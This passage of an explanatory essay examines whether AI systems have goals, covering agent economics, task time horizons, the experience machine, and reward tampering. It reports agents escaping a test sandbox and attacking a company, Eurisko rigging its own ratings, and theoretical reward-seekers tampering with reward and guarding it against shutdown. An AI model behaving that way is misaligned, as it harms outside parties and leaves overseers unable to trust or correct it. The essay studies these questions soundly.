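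Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this. They too think the behaviour comes from training, and they don't claim that the AI has human-style desires. Knowing that the machine follows simple instructions doesn't help much either, since one could say something similar about neurons. Fortnow's objection does count against anyone who starts with the behavioural sense of "want" and later reasons as though the AI had a personality and interests like ours, as he thinks the book does.

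The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, makes an objection that is easier to test. He thinks we use the word "goal" for two very different things. Evolved creatures have bundles of drives, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, that they carry from one situation to another, while programmed systems have narrow targets that depend on context. He says a language model that nobody is using will sit idle forever. He accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce AI systems with drives like an animal's, but he thinks today's developers are breeding something more like a domestic dog.

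The laboratory AI isn't idle, because its script keeps calling it, though an idle model does do nothing. Systems that run for days have already gone well beyond the narrow targets Boudry describes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This is good evidence that agents can persistently work around barriers to pursue something their developers didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence that they have a drive like an animal's, since everything they did arose from a single test.

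### Why companies build agents

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that developers will have strong incentives to train AIs for long projects, mainly because many of the tasks people want done require a system to make plans and carry them out. Suppose a chemist uses an AI that only answers questions. She has to read each suggestion, run the experiment and type in the result. If this takes her 15 minutes each time, 200 experiments in a month take 50 hours of her time. If the AI ran the instruments itself, she might spend only two hours that month checking its work.

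Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that agents should be better at *learning*, because they can choose what to find out. Suppose the catalyst stops working above some temperature, and the AI has to find which of 1,000 possible settings is the limit. If it chooses each test itself, it can find the limit in ten tests by trying the middle setting, discarding half the range and repeating. If it has to learn from whatever tests other people have run, it might need hundreds. The same skill would help it decide which papers to read and how long to think about a problem.

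OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some direct evidence of demand for agents. It reports that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October 2026 was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a survey, the company's researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their best agents for three months. In a separate question about staff, the median was 40% of the team. These researchers build agents for a living, so people in other professions may value agents less.

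Rohin Shah thinks the economic argument shows only that a human and an AI together will pursue a goal, because people want AI to help them achieve their own goals. The chemist could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. If she switched from catalysts to paint, the AI would switch too. It would have no reason to resist, because it was aiming at whatever she wanted rather than at catalysts.

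Shah accepts that this arrangement becomes harder to maintain as AI improves. If the AI's judgement is much better than the chemist's, she does best to leave most decisions to it, and her morning instruction may be just "carry on". He also doesn't think that an AI planning a single day is necessarily safe, since a very capable system could do a lot in a day. But he is still right that a company can buy a system that keeps working on a task for a month and wouldn't object to a new assignment.

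### Capable systems without goals of their own

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more thorough separation, in which very advanced AI takes the form of many services that each do a limited task. In the laboratory, one service would propose compounds, another would book reactors, and a third would check the results for errors. Boudry quotes a later essay in which Drexler describes a single system that calls up dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them.

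If the services together produce a catalyst even when a supplier goes bankrupt, the collection steers towards catalysts in Soares's sense. Drexler's design doesn't avoid that, and probably no useful laboratory could. But the design does make it less likely that any part of the system has a goal extending beyond its own task. The booking service, for example, can do its job without a plan to keep the laboratory running next year. But someone has to divide up the work, and a surprise that no service's task covers may go unhandled.

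*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. It has two parts, one that generates theories to explain observations and one that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain the data as well as possible, rather than to please anyone or achieve anything in the world.

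Such a system could still help to choose experiments. Suppose a catalyst has failed, and the system assigns a 50% probability to each of two explanations, overheating and sulphur. It predicts that a run at a lower temperature would have a 90% chance of success if overheating was the cause and a 10% chance if sulphur was. A run with twice as much catalyst would have a 50% chance under either explanation. The cooler run is more informative, because a success would raise the probability of overheating from 50% to 90%, whereas the other run would leave it at 50%. The system can work this out without having the goal of finding a catalyst.

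Predictions can influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping the system from influencing events through its predictions by asking it what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also expect that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it.

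The proposal is a research plan, so it has no track record to compare with that of agents. If it works, it would show that a system can be very good at science without having goals. But a person or a program would still have to choose the next question and run the next experiment, 200 times over. If a script does this by always running the most promising experiment, the laboratory as a whole is again a system that steers towards catalysts, with the Scientist AI as one component. Bengio and colleagues don't rule out agents altogether, and one use they suggest is checking the actions that agents propose. The designs of Drexler and Bengio are therefore best seen as ways of deciding which part of a system contains the goal and how easily people can change it.

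### How long a task can AI finish?

AI in 2023 was poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares linked these two facts. AI has since become much better at long tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the change with a measure based on how long tasks take human experts. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and works out how the chance of success falls as the human time increases. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish such a task in much less than 12 hours, because the figure refers to the human's time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values, which it took from METR's data file in October 2026:

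| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

METR's highest published figure is at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. This is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

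The intervals in the table are wide, and the horizon at 80% reliability grew much less between the two Claude models than the horizon at 50%. Equal proportional increases in horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

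AI also does worse on real work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success on the company's research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The improvement is fast, but these success rates are still well below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist working in a familiar area can be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks most of the rest comes from the messiness of real work, which benchmarks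 leave out because a computer has to be able to mark the answers.

Soares's argument is about messiness, so the gap fits his view that unforeseen obstacles are the hard part. But the kind of work matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

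### Does a longer horizon mean more wanting?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string the steps together. An agent can get better at this by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and each mistake ruins the task unless repaired. If it repairs none, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. Making a tenth as many mistakes would raise that to about 693, and so would repairing nine out of ten. The time horizon is the same in both cases, but only the agent that repairs its mistakes is steering back towards its target in the way Soares describes.

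To tell them apart, researchers have to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tried to measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given. They gave models tasks that required gathering information, putting effort into reasoning and carrying out a plan, and used smaller subtasks to find out what each model could do. In the laboratory, this would be like checking that the AI can weigh a sample accurately when that is its only task, and then seeing whether it still does so in the middle of a long project. Suppose choosing at random would earn 20 points on the project and full use of its abilities would earn 80. If the AI earns 50, its score is halfway between the two.

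Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance on them. Encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. So a model can be capable without being very goal-directed. The study predates the agents with horizons of 12 hours and more, which may well score higher because their developers trained them to finish long tasks.

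In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues approached the question by studying how models fail. A model that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it repeats a task, while one that fails because it is acting incoherently should fail in different ways. They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures varied, and in several settings larger models failed less consistently than smaller ones.

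This counts against the idea that more capable models automatically become more single-minded, but it doesn't show that they are worse at reaching their goals. Suppose a small model fails 40 times in 100, and 10 of those failures follow no pattern, while a large model fails 10 times in 100, and 7 follow no pattern. The share of failures with no pattern has risen from 25% to 70%, but there are fewer of them, and the large model succeeds 90 times instead of 60.

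So ability and goal-directedness don't always rise together. They probably do on long tasks full of obstacles, because a system that gives up or loses track of its goal won't finish them. The growth in time horizons suggests that AI is getting better at sticking to a goal. But people supplied the goal in almost all of these tests, so we learn much more from them about how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions than about whether it has any goals that it would keep if the instructions changed.

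## What people choose between pleasure and pursuing goals

Kate, the teenager who grew up to be a surgeon, enjoys her work. Suppose someone offers her a machine that will give her the experience of operating brilliantly every day for the rest of her life, while her body floats in a tank. If she operates only because she enjoys it, she should accept, since she would enjoy the machine more. The philosopher Robert Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse. Researchers have since asked hundreds of people about versions of this choice, and the share who refuse depends heavily on the details of the offer.

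### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experiences its user would like. Users choose the experiences in advance, but once inside they don't know they are in a machine. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after other people. In the 1974 version, users come out every two years to choose again. In a version from 1989, they plug in for life. The argument is short:

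1. A person who cared only about how life feels would plug in.
2. Most people wouldn't plug in.
3. So most people care about something besides how life feels.

Philosophers often also conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't follow directly, because the fact that most people value something doesn't prove that everyone ought to. The narrower conclusion, that people care about things besides pleasure, is enough to show that they don't pursue goals only for pleasure. The argument's weak point is its first premise, because someone who cared only about pleasure might still refuse to plug in if they expected the machine to break down.

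Nozick thinks people refuse for three reasons. They want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they want contact with a reality that other people didn't make up. He then imagines other machines that would meet some of these wishes, such as a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever results its user would have produced. It would cure as many patients as Kate would have. If she still refuses to plug in, she must want more than pleasure and cured patients. Nozick suggests that people want to live their lives themselves, which no machine can do for them.

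There are at least four explanations of why people might refuse:

- They have final values other than pleasure, such as knowing the truth about their lives or being with the people they love.
- They value achievement, and the machine gives them only the impression of having achieved something.
- Evolution made idleness unpleasant, so they recoil from a life in a tank.
- They fear giving up the life they know, or they distrust the machine.

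Achievement is a final value worth considering separately from true beliefs and real friends, because someone could have both while a machine did all their work. Someone who cared only about pleasure could still refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they disliked being idle or distrusted the machine. If either reason explains why people refuse, Nozick's argument fails.

### Who would plug in?

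In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused didn't accept the scenario's terms and worried, for example, that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is also a good reason for someone who cares only about pleasure.

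People may also be suspicious of an offer as generous as a lifetime of bliss, since they can be suspicious of much smaller gifts. *Too good to be true* (2024) studied offers of a free cookie, sometimes with $2 added, and concluded that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions.

Felipe De Brigard tested the fear of change by reversing the story. In his version, which The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has taken place in an experience machine, and asks whether you want to leave. De Brigard gave different groups of about 24 students different descriptions of the real life waiting for them:

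| Real life outside the machine | Students who would leave |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Half the people in De Brigard's study chose to stay in the machine rather than leave for Monaco. We would expect nearly all of them to leave if the students in Weijers's study had refused the machine because they valued reality far above pleasure. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be averse to risk, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

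The groups were small, and the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. You also have another reason to stay in the machine, since leaving means losing everyone you know. Wanting to keep your friends isn't obviously a bias, even if you have just learned that they were simulated.

Weijers tried to design a choice in which neither option had the advantage of being the status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. When Weijers asked which would be best for Boris himself, 55% of roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with the 16% who would have plugged into Nozick's.

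Weijers's data suggest that status quo bias is only part of why people refuse, although he had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that it was the best explanation. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he attributed about 16 points of the roughly 40-percentage-point difference to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the last 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. This last step, designed to neutralise the status quo, therefore accounted for less than a third of the difference.

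*The experience machine and the expertise defense* also reports that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. They may be biased about their own lives. Or they may consider only the stranger's welfare when giving advice, but consider everything they care about, including their patients or their children, when choosing for themselves.

### How much is reality worth?

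Boris would have a much more enjoyable life in the machine, so someone could recommend it to him and still think that reality matters. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy. In this version, Boris starts a new life either way, and the machine is certain to work. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality.

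The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A bigger limitation is that people didn't have to give up any happiness to choose reality. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that reality matters would therefore have a reason to choose it, even if they didn't value it much.

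Suppose Kate's ordinary life gives her 50 units of pleasure, and she values living in reality as much as another 10 units. She will refuse a machine that offers 55 units but accept one that offers 80. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and thinks many people hold it. It fits the answers about Boris in both studies and explains why so few of De Brigard's students would swap a pleasant simulation for a real prison. On this reading, most people value something besides pleasure, but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

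Much of that extra value seems to come from other people. In 2018, Weijers asked 140 American adults about a machine with no real people in it, and 42% said they should accept. He told another group of 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% said they should accept. The second group would still lose contact with reality by accepting, but not with anyone they loved. The essay *contact with reality* similarly argues that what someone gives up by plugging in depends on the relationships, duties and chances to do good they would have had outside.

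The 42% in this study is much higher than the 16% among Weijers's students, but it doesn't show that attitudes had changed. The participants were different, and this machine would also free people from the health problems of normal life.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of their participants would plug into the experience machine, while 53% would take an "experience pill" that makes a person feel much better without changing how they perceive the world. According to the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), 89% would take a pill that improved their overall functioning.

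Kate could take the experience pill and go on treating real patients, so its greater popularity suggests that people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing contact with the real world. People may also prefer the pill because it is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. The popularity of the functioning pill fits the idea that people value doing things well, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who functions better will probably also enjoy life more.

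### Being busy and being idle

A user of the experience machine would feel busy, so people's choices about whether to use it don't show what they think of real idleness. To find that out, researchers have to put people in situations where they have nothing to do.

*Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* (Christopher Hsee and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which students had 15 minutes to fill between two questionnaires. They could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or walk to a distant drop-off point and back, which took most of the time. They received a chocolate at either place. The share of students who walked was 32% when both places offered the same chocolate and 59% when the chocolates were different, although neither kind was more popular in general. The students who walked felt happier afterwards, and in a second experiment so did students who had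 to walk.

Probably few students wanted a particular chocolate enough to walk for a quarter of an hour to get it. The chocolate seems to have given them an excuse to walk, which they would enjoy more than sitting still. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to exert themselves without a reason, even when they would feel better for it, because our ancestors had to save energy. The experiment supports the idea that idleness is unpleasant. It also gives some support to Frankfurt's claim that people need something to do, though getting a different chocolate is far from being a final end. The experiment also shows that people are not very good at pursuing pleasure, since two thirds of the students chose the less enjoyable option when the chocolates were the same.

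A better-known study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes. They could press a button to give themselves an electric shock, which they had felt beforehand. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many participants found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they shocked themselves.

*Is thinking really aversive?*, a commentary on the study, disputes this. It points out that 57% of the participants never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. Each shock probably lasted no more than a second or two, so almost everyone spent almost all of the 15 minutes just thinking. The 26% who took one or two shocks may have been curious. Curiosity is a less convincing explanation for people who kept pressing, but they were a small minority.

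An experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) is better evidence that people value achievement as well as activity. They paid students to build Lego figures, with slightly less money for each new one. In one group, the finished figures stayed on the desk, while in the other, an experimenter took each figure apart as the student built the next. The pay and the work were the same, but the first group built about 11 figures on average before stopping and the second about 7. If the students had only wanted something to do, it shouldn't have mattered what happened to the figures. But they may have enjoyed the work more when its results lasted, so this doesn't prove that they wanted the results for their own sake.

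### Rats with levers

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. Rats with electrodes in certain areas pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy later gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. Some rats spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

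People have behaved in similar ways. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had given her an electrode to relieve chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations, and she stimulated herself for whole days, neglecting her family and her hygiene. People with severe addictions also sacrifice jobs and friendships for a drug. If they do this for pleasure, then some people choose something like the experience machine when it is actually available to them.

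But they may not be doing it for pleasure, since, as Robinson and Berridge argue, "wanting" can occur without liking. In a 2003 study by Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues, mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food than normal mice and were less easily distracted, but their faces showed no more enjoyment when they got it. In studies of people taking drugs, the rise in dopamine correlates with how much they want more of the drug, but not with how much they say they like it.

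Animals can even want something they have never enjoyed. Rats normally dislike salt water that is much stronger than seawater. Amy Tindell and colleagues (2009) made rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. Brain signals associated with "wanting" then responded to the prospect of intense salt, although the rats had never enjoyed its taste.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever, or a person with an addiction, may therefore feel a strong urge without much pleasure. This weakens the evidence that people and animals choose pleasure over everything else. It also weakens some evidence on the other side, because a person may work on a project every weekend out of an urge they neither enjoy nor endorse. Strong pursuit alone doesn't show that someone enjoys what they pursue, or that it is one of their final values. It helps to also know what they choose on reflection, which the experience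 machine surveys at least try to measure.

### Comparing the four explanations

Each explanation accounts for some of these findings and has trouble with others.

| Explanation | Findings in its favour | Findings it has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| People have final values other than pleasure | 73 of 81 people chose reality when both lives were equally happy. More people accepted the machine when their families had gone. | Half of De Brigard's students turned down a real life of wealth and art. |
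| People value achievement | Students built more figures when the figures lasted. | Just over half of Weijers's students chose the machine for Boris, although he would achieve nothing in it. |
| Evolution made idleness unpleasant | Students who walked were happier than students who waited. | Most people refuse Nozick's machine, although they would never feel idle in it. |
| People fear change or distrust the machine | A third of those who refused doubted the terms of the offer. The answers changed when Boris's past was split evenly. | Most people still chose reality when Boris faced a new life either way and the machine was certain to work. |

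Evolution seems to be the weakest explanation for why people refuse the machine. It would work only if people imagined being bored in the machine, contrary to the thought experiment. It explains much better why people look for things to do on an ordinary afternoon.

Fear and distrust clearly affect the answers, but they don't explain Rowland's result. The best explanation of the surveys is probably that most people have some final values other than pleasure, especially attachments to other people, and that fear and distrust make these values look stronger than they are. It is harder to say how much these values concern achievement, because none of the surveys offered people Nozick's result machine. A good test would be to offer Kate a life in which her patients really recover and her friends are real, but a machine does the surgery while she feels that she is doing it.

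Matthew Silverstein argues that refusing the experience machine is no evidence against hedonism, even when people sincerely say they value reality, because pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he has to appeal to unconscious desires for which there is little evidence. Even if he is right about where the desire comes from, it may no longer aim at pleasure. Kate's devotion to her husband, for example, may have grown because he made her happy, but it continued after he died.

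### Do all people want the same thing?

In every survey some people chose the machine and others refused it, but all of these explanations are about what people in general want. The two groups may have different final values, and neither has to be mistaken about what it wants. On this view, some people have life goals, such as raising a family or solving a scientific problem, that they don't pursue as a means to pleasure. Others care mainly about enjoying their lives, and would drop a project if they found something more pleasant.

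Among Weijers's American participants, those who were more interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed more often in the past week, were more likely to say they should plug in. Some of these links may be due to chance, because he tested many characteristics and hadn't yet corrected for the number of tests.

The link with depression also shows that someone can accept the machine without being a hedonist. If Kate's life gave her only 10 units of pleasure instead of 50, she would have more to gain from the machine, even if she still valued reality at 10. But three of De Brigard's 24 students preferred a real prison to a simulated life they already knew. Unless they misunderstood the question, they care about reality much more than Kate does.

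We can't tell from a single percentage whether everyone in a group gives reality moderate weight, or some give it enormous weight and others none. Finding out requires asking the same people about several versions of the scenario. Guido Löhr did this in 2018 and found that even philosophers answered inconsistently across versions, and were only slightly more consistent than other people. So some people may have no settled view about how much pleasure they would accept in exchange for reality.

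## Whether an AI that could satisfy itself cheaply would stop pursuing goals

Nobody can build a person an experience machine yet, but the laboratory AI already has something like one, since it only has to write 100 in the file that holds its score. In a 2018 tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would always take a shortcut like this. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the contentedly idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, states that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function".

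The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as a tongue-in-cheek reply to Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how hard that is and alter itself so that it no longer cared about paperclips. The post also cites a similar idea in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which clever machines do a task only if that is easier than getting out of it.

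Behind the joke is an argument worth taking seriously:

1. The AI tries to get as much reward as it can.
2. It can find out what produces its reward and tamper with it.
3. Tampering is easier than almost any task people would set it.
4. Given two ways to get the same reward, it takes the easier one.
5. So it tampers with its reward and doesn't do the task.
6. Once it has all the reward it can get, it has no reason to do anything else.

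The premise about ease assumes that the AI dislikes effort, as people do, but a program might not. The argument doesn't need this premise, though. If chemistry would earn the AI a score of about 60 and editing the file would certainly earn it 100, an AI that wants a high score has reason to edit the file even if it doesn't mind effort.

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes an early case of something like this. Douglas Lenat developed the program Eurisko in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. He would leave it running overnight and sometimes find in the morning that it had shut itself down. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and the surest way to make no errors was to do nothing. Another time, one of its rules searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among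 their proposers, which earned it a very high rating though it had contributed nothing. Lenat solved this by moving the rating code to where Eurisko couldn't change it.

Eurisko is good evidence that a program can tamper with its own standards. But it was very simple compared with today's programs, so it is weak evidence about whether a system that understood what it was doing would choose to do so.

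### Judging the edit by what the AI wants now

Suppose the laboratory AI wants a catalyst. It values finding one at 100 and has a 50% chance of success if it keeps looking. It could instead rewrite itself so that all it wants is a high number in the file, and then write 100 there. The rewrite is worth 100 by the values the AI would have afterwards, but nothing by the values it has now, because it would stop looking for a catalyst. Continuing to look is worth 50 by its current values.

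Tomasik (2014) suggests that whether an agent wireheads depends roughly on whether it judges an action by its present standards or by those it will have afterwards. An agent that uses its future standards can make an action look good by rewriting them, which is harder for an agent that uses its present ones. Judging by present standards is also Bostrom's argument for preserving one's goals, here applied to an unusually tempting change, and people who refuse the experience machine may be reasoning the same way.

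Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves. He also expects simple learners to do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb and stays there. An AI that avoids wireheading may still want the wrong thing. For example, an AI that really wants a cheaper catalyst than the present one might be satisfied with one that works for only an afternoon.

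Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. He concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving AI above a certain level of ability, although many people think such systems would choose not to wirehead. Lenat's solution probably wouldn't work on a superintelligence, which could break through the protection, get someone else to remove it, or try to influence its designers. An AI could also alter its sensors, its memory or its model of the world instead of its reward.

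These are good reasons to doubt that developers could prevent a superintelligence from wireheading, but weaker reasons to think it would want to wirehead, and Tomasik's argument is about what it would want.

### Does training by reward create a desire for reward?

Bach assumes that the AI tries to get as much reward as it can, but Turner predicts that training by reward won't usually produce such an AI.

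Many systems that learn from reward also learn to estimate how good situations and actions are, and use these estimates to choose what to do. Training moves the estimates towards the reward, but only for things the system has tried. If the laboratory AI never edited the file during training, it hasn't learned to rate editing files highly. It may still predict that the edit would raise its score, just as someone who has never taken heroin may know that it would feel wonderful. Many people avoid heroin for that reason, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an opioid addiction do the reverse of what Bach's AI does and reduce their own reward by taking naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

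The situation is different if the AI edits the file by accident during training. Suppose it does so in one project out of 1,000 and scores 100 instead of its usual 60. The learning algorithm then strengthens whatever led to the edit, so the AI edits the file a little more often in later projects and scores 100 each time. By the end of training, it may have a habit of editing the file in every project, even if it has never wanted a high score.

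According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, Gwern Branwen disagrees with Turner and has argued that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. Both could be right about different systems. A system that chooses the action with the highest predicted reward will edit the file as soon as it predicts the result correctly, even if it has never edited it before, whereas a system that has only learned which actions to take will not.

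*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes another route to wanting reward. It considers an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. A high score is meant to signal that something in the world has gone well. One hypothesis is that good chemistry pleased the developers. Another is that the score itself is what counts. During ordinary work the two fit the evidence equally well, because good chemistry always comes with a high score. If the agent tests them by editing the file, it receives a high score, as the second hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute this second hypothesis.

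This is a serious problem for an agent that is unsure what its goal is and treats reward as evidence about it. It is much less serious for an AI that already wanted a catalyst when its training ended, since that AI isn't trying to find out what its goal is.

### Four agents with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine giving various agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs before it receives them. The agents have unlimited computing power and always take the action with the highest expected value. They differ only in what they value:

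- A *reinforcement learner* values its reward signal. It uses the box to set the signal to the maximum.
- A *goal-seeker* values observing that its goal has been achieved. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal.
- A *prediction-seeker* values predicting its next input correctly. It uses the box to feed itself something easy to predict.
- A *knowledge-seeker* values learning about its environment. It mostly leaves the box alone, because the box can't teach it anything about the world outside.

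The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that it has such a box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having one, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would otherwise get, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the maximum if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

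$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, a probability of just over two thirds is enough. If it earns 0.9, the agent may keep working honestly until the probability is about 91%, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain from the box.

The result for the goal-seeker seems to contradict Tomasik, who expects an agent with goals to refuse, but the two agents have different kinds of goal. Ring and Orseau's agent aims to *see* a catalyst, while Tomasik's aims for one to *exist*. Hibbard (2013) makes a similar distinction in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He considers the box a precise analogy to the electrodes in Olds and Milner's rats when the agent has a reward signal, but thinks no precise analogy is possible for an agent without one.

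So Bach's prediction is plausible for agents that care about their own inputs, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have to be that kind of agent.

### What a reward-seeker does next

Suppose the AI does want reward and has tampered with it to receive the maximum. Bach concludes that the AI then has nothing left to do. Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt this. In the second part of their paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case they examine, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The agent then gets its reward exactly as long as its original code survives, so the best strategy for a reinforcement learner is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive.

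Such an agent can also stay alert to threats, because it has to fake only its reward and can go on receiving accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they observe, which leaves them unable to see threats. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems, but even outside their special case, an agent that could lose its source of reward has a reason to protect it.

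The strength of this reason depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose a button gives the AI 1 unit of reward per period, and in each period the AI has a 1% chance of losing the button for good. If it keeps pressing, it can expect $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$ units. If it first spends five periods making the button safer, it gets no reward during that time and still runs the 1% risk, but afterwards the risk falls to 0.1%. It has a 95% chance of still having the button after five periods, and can then expect 1,000 units from it. Its expected total is therefore about 951 units, so the work is well worth doing.

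An impatient AI would see it differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, it counts a unit of reward as worth only 90% as much for each period it has to wait. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the two options are worth

$$\text{press now: } \frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{work first: } \frac{(0.99\gamma)^5}{1-0.999\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Press now | Work for five periods first |
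|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 951 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 82 |
| 0.97 | 25 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

The two options are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.966. Below that, the AI stays at the button, as Bach would predict.

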